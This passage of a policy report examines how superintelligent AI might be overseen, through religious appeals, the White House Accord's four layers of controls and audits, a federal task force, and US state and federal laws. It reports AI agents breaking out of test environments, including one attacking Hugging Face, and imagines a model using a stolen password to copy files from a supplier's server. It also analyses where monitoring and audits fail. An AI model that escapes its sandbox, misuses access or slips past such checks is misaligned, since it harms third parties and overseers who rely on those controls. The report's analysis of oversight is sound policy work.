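Few of the other religious statements concern superintelligence, and those that do ask for fairly weak institutions. Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint text in Rome the day after the Statement appeared, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. They declared a "collective moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and "desired by the broader public". They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems but did not say who should do it. Moore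 and Kim signed this text too, along with Rabbi David Bashevkin, the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman and others.

Moore had already appealed directly to President Trump. In a 2025 letter, he and the Reverend Samuel Rodriguez opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News reported that they asked for an advisory council, or for an existing agency to convene leaders to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Trump had the power to grant either request, but a president can also ignore or dissolve an advisory council.

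The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, has been more specific about weapons than about powerful AI in general. In 2023 its central committee invited member churches to press their governments for regulation and "accountability frameworks", but it named no body to run them (World Council of Churches, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023). In February 2026 the council hosted a panel on the risks of artificial general intelligence and the race between the United States and China, but the panel did not represent a council position.

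Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches, supports a pre-emptive global ban on fully autonomous weapons. In his *WCC general secretary address* (World Council of Churches, 2026), he says "meaningful human control" has three requirements: people must be able to interrupt the system at any stage, operators must understand what it can and cannot do, and identifiable people must answer for the harm. *Joint declaration signed in Geneva against use of AI in warfare* (Palombaro, 2026) reports that the council and 225 other signatories asked technology companies in June 2026 to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain". This request needs no treaty, but it works only if most suppliers agree.

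Buddhist, Muslim and Jewish organisations have followed a similar pattern. The Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International works with the World Council of Churches and the Catholic group Pax Christi in the Stop Killer Robots campaign, as Letman (2026) reported. The interfaith network Religions for Peace has four objectives on AI, which concern AI-enabled weapons, military technology and security, according to its *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026). Its Japanese branch organised a 2024 meeting in Hiroshima with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The meeting produced a declaration supporting the Rome Call, a 2020 set of ethical principles for AI whose first signatories included Microsoft and IBM. Signing the Rome Call does not subject anyone to inspection.

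Companies have also asked religious leaders for advice. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in spring 2026 to discuss how to build ethics into their products. Agreement was hard even there. "Religious communities see priorities differently," Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such meetings are consultation rather than oversight, because a company that asks for moral advice can choose its advisers and disregard what they say.

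Proposals on weapons are probably more concrete because the harm is easy to picture and states already discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. A church that wants limits on superintelligence has no comparable negotiation to join.

### The Castel Gandolfo declaration

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly addressed the dangers of both AI and nuclear weapons on 14–16 July 2026. Two organisations that campaign against nuclear war initiated it, and the Vatican hosted it at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo (Peace and Health Blog, *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons*, 2026). The roughly 200 participants included about 30 Nobel laureates and 20 leading AI researchers (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026), although their attendance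 did not commit their employers to anything. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attended, and five cardinals spoke.

The participants adopted a declaration in their own names, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It has six principles. The participants hold that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, described this as a treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems", but the declaration's wording is narrower. A state could still make careful use of AI, for example to sort satellite images of missile silos. The participants do not define "reckless", and each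 nuclear state would presumably describe its own systems as careful.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A president might have eight minutes to respond to a reported attack, after an AI system has filtered the radar data, put the probability of an attack at 97 per cent and ranked the possible responses. If the president chooses the first one, a human has made the final decision and the treaty's main aim is met on paper, but the AI system's output has determined nearly everything that mattered. The president would fail Pillay's second requirement, having no idea how the system reached its figure. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), an account by Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement that helped organise the assembly, reports that participants repeatedly returned to the question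 of how to define meaningful human control.

The participants also ask nuclear states to conduct fail-safe reviews, to make their forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. In such a review, a state searches its own weapons, warning systems and communications for ways a fault or an intruder could cause a launch. It might find that someone could feed false data into an early-warning system through a contractor's software update. This is the most practical request in the declaration, because a state can act without waiting for its rivals or revealing its secrets to foreign inspectors. However, that secrecy also means outsiders could not tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

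The participants are in some ways less strict about AI development than the 2025 drafters. They say that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, and no government should permit it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". They do not ask for a ban on superintelligence. A rule about fully automated self-improvement gives a regulator something more definite to look for than "superintelligence". But the participants do not say who decides whether the means to halt a system would work, and a developer may sincerely believe in an off switch that later fails. A company could also avoid the "fully automated" condition by keeping one engineer to approve each step.

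They also want a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, with verification (methods for checking that others are keeping the agreement) and evaluations inside and outside companies. For institutions, they ask only for more research and dialogue, whereas the 2025 drafters had at least said the institution should have enforcement powers. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules.

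### Could the Vatican mediate between Washington and Beijing?

A coordinated slowdown would need the United States and China above all. Some people, including Wiaterek in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* (2025), have raised the idea that the Vatican could bring them together. A convener invites the parties and provides a room, while a mediator works on the terms of an agreement and needs both sides to accept it in that role.

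The Vatican can clearly bring people together. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the July assembly, said it had gathered people whom arguably nobody else could, Religion Watch reported. Presidents Trump and Zelensky talked in St Peter's Basilica before Pope Francis's funeral. The Vatican's record as a mediator is more mixed. John Paul II's envoys settled a dispute over islands that had brought Argentina and Chile close to war in 1978, but both countries were largely Catholic and had asked for his help. The historian Massimo Faggioli argues that states today do not accept the Holy See as "a real mediator between countries at war", according to Religion Watch's *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV*. Trump suggested the Vatican as a venue for talks between Russia and Ukraine, but no concrete agreement followed, according to Digital Watch's *The Vatican’s peace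 test*.

China is the main obstacle. Beijing and the Holy See have quarrelled over the appointment of bishops, and a person interviewed for National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the ‘AI Arms Race’?* said that the United States was at least willing to listen to the Pope but China was "absolutely not willing". That may be too strong, since Xi Jinping has advocated global governance of AI, though Catholic observers disagree about his sincerity, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of the encyclical, *Pope Leo XIV’s First AI Encyclical* (2026). This is evidence that Chinese scholars are reading Leo, but very weak evidence that their government would let him carry messages.

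American willingness has limits too. The US ambassador to the Holy See said that Washington welcomes the Vatican's input on AI regulation, according to National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch*. But Trump had criticised Leo the month before, and Letman writes that Trump falsely accused the Pope of supporting a nuclear-armed Iran. The Holy See's own offer is modest. In July 2026 Leo told a United Nations AI summit that it was open to dialogue, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*. It looks realistic for the Vatican to host a first meeting of scientists from both countries, but not to broker a treaty unless both governments ask.

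### What moral authority can and cannot do

After a seminar at the Vatican, Gardels imagined a Silicon Valley executive asking, "How much compute does the Pope have?" The question echoes Stalin's dismissal of the Church for having no military divisions. Gardels responds with the example of Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement that drew on Catholic faith and, in his telling, triumphed over the armed Soviet bloc.

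The example shows how moral authority can work, but it also needed economic pressure. Solidarity had about ten million members who could stop Poland's shipyards and factories, and the Soviet Union was struggling to pay for its empire. Faith helped people trust one another and take risks together, and the strikes gave the government a reason to negotiate. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be engineers who refuse certain work, or voters who make oversight an election issue. Mares reported that David Gross, another Nobel laureate in physics, expected change to come from the public and not from government leaders. Anna Ikeda of Soka Gakkai says mass protest in the 1980s helped push leaders into cutting their nuclear arsenals, though historians still argue over how much the marches contributed.

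Religious networks have the reach for such a campaign. Schmidt estimated that he might reach a million people and the Pope two billion. Turning that reach into law is a separate problem. Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of Religions for Peace, said of his own movement, "We have not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action."

Finding out whether a model deceives its testers, or whether a hidden data centre is training a new one, takes engineers and access, and usually a legal power to demand both. Moral authority cannot replace these. Religious bodies can contribute much less to the first of the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus, than to the second, public consent. If that consent is to mean more than a poll, somebody has to explain the choice to people who will never read a technical report, and then hear their answer. Churches, mosques and temples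 already meet every week in places where no AI company or regulator has an office. They could hold that discussion without waiting for a treaty, provided they were prepared to report an answer their leaders did not like.

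## The White House Accord: company controls, outside auditors and board committees

The executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could commit their companies to oversight, unlike the people who drafted the Vatican appeals. They met President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories besides Trump: the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk for xAI. By December the White House was listing SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

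The accord's commitments are formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the text at length. They fill one page, followed by a page of signatures. The signatories start from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". On that view, the developer is its own first overseer, and most of the page is about who checks the developer's work.

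### The four layers

Each company promised to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during training as well as deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any faults.
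3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and listed companies organise their financial controls similarly. The people closest to the work know it best but have the most reason to excuse a fault, so each further layer of review adds someone who knows less of the detail but, ideally, has less to lose by reporting a problem.

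Including training is a strength of the accord, because a rule that applied only at release would not cover what a model does inside the laboratory. Mascellino connects the promise about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in Anthropic's case four times.

"As intended" is a weaker standard than it appears, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer decides to review one in every thousand actions its model takes. An auditor who confirms this rate can report that the control works as intended, even if a competent engineer would have wanted to review one in ten. The third layer therefore mainly audits controls rather than evaluating the model. A company may hire an evaluator to test the model directly, and a good evaluator might insist on doing so, but the signatories did not promise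 it.

### One fault, followed through a company

In a hypothetical case, a developer is training a model to find weaknesses in software. The test network should be closed, but an engineer has left an internet connection open by mistake. The model finds an old password, uses it to log in to a supplier's server, copies some files that help with its task and carries on.

Monitoring software detects the odd traffic and alerts the engineer on duty, who can stop the training run within minutes. But she has had two hundred alerts that week, nearly all of them false, so she closes this one too.

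The internal team reviews a sample of closed alerts every month. Three weeks later it comes across this one and works out what happened. It can tell the engineers to shut the connection and can ask for a wider search. It is less clear whether it can delay the model's launch, which is due in ten days. The signatories agreed to "empower" such a team without listing its powers, and its head presumably reports to an executive who wants the launch to go ahead.

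The external auditor arrives in the spring. It learns about the break-in if its contract includes training and the company hands over the alert records, but probably not if the contract covers only the released product. In either case, the auditor cannot stop anything, but it can write a report, which goes to the board committee.

The committee members are the first people in this scenario with power over the chief executive. They can demand an explanation and press the full board to withdraw the model. But they rely on what the others wrote, which may describe the break-in as "a configuration issue, since resolved". By then, the model has also been on sale for months.

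The supplier may never hear of it, because none of the four layers requires anyone to inform the victim, the government or the public. Some state laws, however, now require reports of serious incidents.

This arrangement works decently against honest mistakes, since four sets of people can notice what the engineer missed. It is much less useful when the executives know about a fault and want to release the model anyway, because everyone who learns of the fault works for the company, has a contract with it or sits on its board. Directors who are independent of the management can still be easy to remove. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

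### What the signatories left out

The accord creates no legal duty. Business Standard reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but courts cannot enforce it as they can a constitution. The signatories also did not agree on any penalty for a company that skips a layer of oversight or ignores its auditor.

The signatories also named no common auditing method and no body to accredit auditors, so each company can decide who counts as independent and what an audit involves. They expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but nobody has to publish anything, and customers have no right to read the auditor's report or even a summary of it.

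The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could close some of these gaps by using those meetings to settle on a shared method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

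The accord's reach is also uncertain. Crowell & Moring point out that the text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and only six have signed. A hospital that builds a diagnostic service on a signatory's model, for example, has made no commitment under the accord.

### Government review before release

The accord is separate from the June 2026 order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model. The first part of that order is about defending the government's own computer systems, including military ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The part relevant to this report sets up a process for deciding which models deserve government scrutiny.

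The order gave several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office, 60 days to create a classified set of tests, Washington Technology reported. The National Security Agency then uses the results to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Coverage depends on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it, which avoids a threshold that goes out of date. But the government has to test a model, or at least know a good deal about it, before deciding whether it is covered.

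Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. They briefed companies on it three days later but would not release it to the public, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor noted that a company that wasn't at the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in to rules it had not seen. Nolan (2026) described critics who warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

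Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could publish who reviews a model, for how long, and what happens if they find something alarming, without revealing any test questions.

The review covers the model, while the accord's auditor examines the company's controls, so the two could complement each other. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed for a month, the finding would be useful to the government's testers, but the four layers include no step for sharing it with them.

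In 2026 the government used powers outside the accord to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend the model. A developer considering refusing a voluntary review therefore knows that officials may be able to act without its consent. Such emergency powers are stronger than anything in the accord, but they do not replace routine checks, because officials must first find out that a model needs to be stopped.

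### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy. It answers directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

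The task force's main job is to write a report within 120 days on the risks of AI and on how much responsibility the federal government should have for it. The members will examine existing statutes and steps Congress might take, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

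At that October meeting the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third comes closest to loss of control. The members also agreed to develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

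In November they discussed cyberattacks on banks, power companies and other critical services. Michael reported progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, and members discussed how to let companies disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If those standards take effect, the supplier's break-in from the imagined case would at least be reported to a government office.

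The Force is a coordinating group, not a regulator. It has no inspectors and no authority to license models or order a company to halt training. Its goals can also conflict. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the president wanted a group to make sure the United States stays the leader in superintelligence and puts Americans' interests first, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. An official responsible for keeping the country ahead may be slow to recommend anything that would delay the leading companies.

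Among the members, Ferguson's agency, the FTC, has the most obvious legal authority over the signatories because it can bring claims of deceptive practice. It might be able to act against a company that advertised an audit it never had, but a company that hired a lenient auditor would technically have kept its promise.

### What the companies have done since October

The accord had no timetable for two months. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House then announced. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as follows.

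| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because anyone can now ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, and it would be embarrassing for a company to admit that it doesn't yet. Still, the White House announced a set of deadlines and reported no audit findings. Some of the work may also be easy, since many developers already have internal safety teams.

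Oddly, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An auditor could use the month to help write sensible standards, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped design, which is a familiar way for auditors to lose their independence.

### The administration's case

Supporters of the accord can argue that it was the fastest route to any outside checking. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have an auditor about three months after signing, while Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. The argument is most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

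The companies also know their systems far better than any ministry does. Legislators who wrote detailed monitoring rules in 2026 would have to guess which methods will still work in 2028, whereas engineers who meet regularly can change a standard as soon as it fails on a new model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported by The Straits Times that it is "the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility".

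Trump also believes that new regulation would endanger the US lead over China. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," he told the executives, according to The Straits Times. If he is right that the winner of the race gains lasting power, even a safety rule that works well could do more harm than good if it put China ahead.

Choosing a voluntary accord now does not rule out a law later. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the Force's report could start that process. By then Congress would have some evidence about matters such as what an audit costs and which controls fail. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).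 He is not a neutral judge, but getting competitors to make the same four promises in public is an achievement.

### Would the companies keep a costly promise?

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Self-policing becomes a problem when safety is expensive. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault two weeks before a launch, the repair will take two months, and a rival is about to release a competing model. Under the accord, a company that delays its launch to fix the fault bears all the lost business itself, whereas a law binding both companies would keep it from losing customers to a less careful rival.

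The companies' record on disclosure is discouraging. After one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts. CNA reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered the breakouts. The companies may have needed the time to investigate, but the accord leaves them in control of this kind of information.

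Crowell & Moring notes that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The breakouts of 2026 happened anyway. This is weak evidence against the approach, since nobody knows how many incidents the earlier commitments prevented. But the 2023 commitments do count against the idea that the country needs to try voluntary commitments first before it can legislate.

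The argument from China is an argument against delay, so it also proves less than its supporters want. An audit takes about the same time whether it is voluntary or required by law, so if the six intend to carry out these audits, a legal requirement should not slow them down much. A defender can reply that legislation rarely stops at what companies have already agreed to, and that a badly drafted statute is hard to repeal. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns what Congress might add, not the four layers themselves.

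### Who chooses the auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the third layer in the most detail, arguing that the signatories never settled who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests only what falls within it and issues a favourable report. Customers may then mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. The problem is worse if the evaluator also helped to design the controls.

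She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She also argues that the job requires two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how a model might attack a network, and assurance professionals know how to examine records and controls, but people with one skill don't necessarily have the other.

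Avani Desai discloses in her article that she is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring Schellman business and keep some competitors out, so her enthusiasm for accreditation deserves some caution. But anyone can check her main complaint, that the one-page text does not define independence, by reading it.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and presumably pays it and can decline to renew its contract. This gives the auditor a financial reason to please the company, a weakness that financial auditing shares. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and failed to stop the accounting fraud that led both firms to collapse. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting work auditors may do for their clients and creating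 a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay their financial auditors, so payment by the client need not ruin an audit, but it took a law and an inspector to make that arrangement credible, and the accord provides neither.

Two of the companies that signed the accord had already promised closer outside scrutiny than it requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of visiting it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Occasional visits from an auditor would satisfy the accord, which both companies signed seventeen days later.

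An embedded evaluator might have seen the alert about the supplier's server the next morning instead of the following spring. A visiting auditor sees the records a company has prepared, whereas someone who is there every day can notice that a team has stopped using a safeguard because it slows the work. The drawback is that people who share an office for a year tend to become friends. The evaluators would also be there by invitation. To be independent, in the sense that the developer could not dismiss them at will, they would need a fixed term or an employer whose funding the developer could not cut off.

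## Laws and bills that require tests, audits or regulators

A statute can force a company to accept an outside check and penalise it for refusing, neither of which the signatories of the White House Accord did. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before they signed, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would require federal testing of the largest AI models and includes a legal definition of superintelligence.

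### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Under the bill, a system counts as "artificial superintelligence" if it has all three of these traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

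This threshold is lower than usual. A system that only matched human performance on most tasks could qualify, and many researchers would call that AGI. The words "easily be modified" lower the threshold further, since competent engineers could disagree about how much work counts as easy.

A company's duties depend on compute rather than on this definition, because the bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different test, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. If better training methods made a dangerous model possible with half that compute, the department could not require its developer to take part until Congress acted.

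The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests. Its staff would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. If the department asked, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers set during training). Having the weights would let an evaluator test the model with its safeguards removed.

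Some of the definitions are too broad to help testers much, so officials would have to decide for themselves which incidents mattered. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, so a chatbot that writes six paragraphs when told to write five would qualify. Adverse incidents also include a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which nobody can measure by testing one model in a secure room.

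A developer that refused to take part in the tests, or released a model without taking part, would owe at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Like the imaginary one-sentence law in the first section, the bill requires a developer to take part in the tests, not to pass them. The ban also covers only deployment outside the developer's custody, but the duty to take part begins earlier, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer.

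The tests are meant to inform a permanent system. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan covering licences, certification, a possible new agency and continuous monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing. Officials would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bipartisan bill, from Hawley and Blumenthal, does not itself propose nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

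Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. It also argued that a duty to supply information, backed by such a penalty, is regulation in practice and would certainly grow. That is a fair description of the bill. Whether growth would be a fault depends on what the tests find, and the senators say they want that evidence before Congress decides.

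The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What three states require

State legislatures have moved faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois adopted its two thresholds. A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. In September 2026 California added two laws about the people who assess AI systems. The table compares the newer laws. Its sources are the Illinois General Assembly's text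 of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the California texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and the law firm Wiley's summary of the New York law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Law | Who is covered | What is checked | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and with the company's own safety framework, by a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public and the state, after the company's redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
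| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Published frameworks, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, by a state office | The public sees the frameworks; the office receives the rest | The same maximum penalties |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state to designate them as expert | Their competence, methods and independence | The state agency and the legislature | Suspension or loss of the designation |
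| California AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts an audit needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | The auditor's independence and conduct | The public sees the register; the audited company gets the audit report | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company's own promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said it aimed to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves, while SB 315 requires someone else to verify them.

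The main document is the safety framework, in which a company sets out how it will find and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

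Because the company writes its own framework, the auditor largely measures it against its own promises. A promise of "appropriate" investigation is much harder to break than a promise to investigate every security alert within a day, so penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vaguely. The accord has a similar weakness, since it lets companies decide what their controls are intended to do. Illinois reduces the problem a little by requiring companies to publish the framework, which lets critics point out the vague parts, and by requiring the auditor to assess internal controls in detail.

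The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it also sends a redacted copy to the state. If the auditor found that monitoring was off for three weeks and the company redacted that paragraph on cybersecurity grounds, the attorney general would learn what kind of material was missing and why, but would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to find out what the paragraph said.

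A company that fails an audit under this Act faces no penalty unless the attorney general sues, and nobody else can sue under the Act. The company can also keep selling the model while it fixes the fault, because the Act gives no official the power to withdraw a model that an auditor finds unsafe.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislators defined such incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or hurt, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at a supplier's server imagined in the previous section would probably not qualify, since the model copied some files and injured nobody.

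A less prominent provision may be the most useful for overseeing superintelligence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of frontier models. This covers the period before release, when a system could already be improving itself. However, the developer writes the summaries itself, and the state gets no right to test the model.

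### New York: reports to a new state office

New York was nearly the first state to require audits. The RAISE Act still required a yearly independent audit when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 removed the audit requirement and brought the law closer to California's.

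The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires a published framework, a report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. These duties resemble those in Illinois, but the law does not require an audit. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator, receives the reports. It can write further reporting rules to respond to new kinds of incidents without waiting for the legislature.

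National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers can already register through an online portal in New York, and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. The centre could become the most independent evaluator in any of the three states, because no developer chooses it. But the duties Wiley lists do not require developers to give such a centre a model to test, so it may have to rely on invitations from developers or test the public version.

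Hochul is also considering requiring emergency shut-off mechanisms that could isolate or turn off a model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This requirement would address loss of control more directly than any existing state duty, but someone would need to test whether the mechanism works against a model that is trying to avoid it.

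### California: rules for the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, but neither law requires AI companies to undergo an audit.

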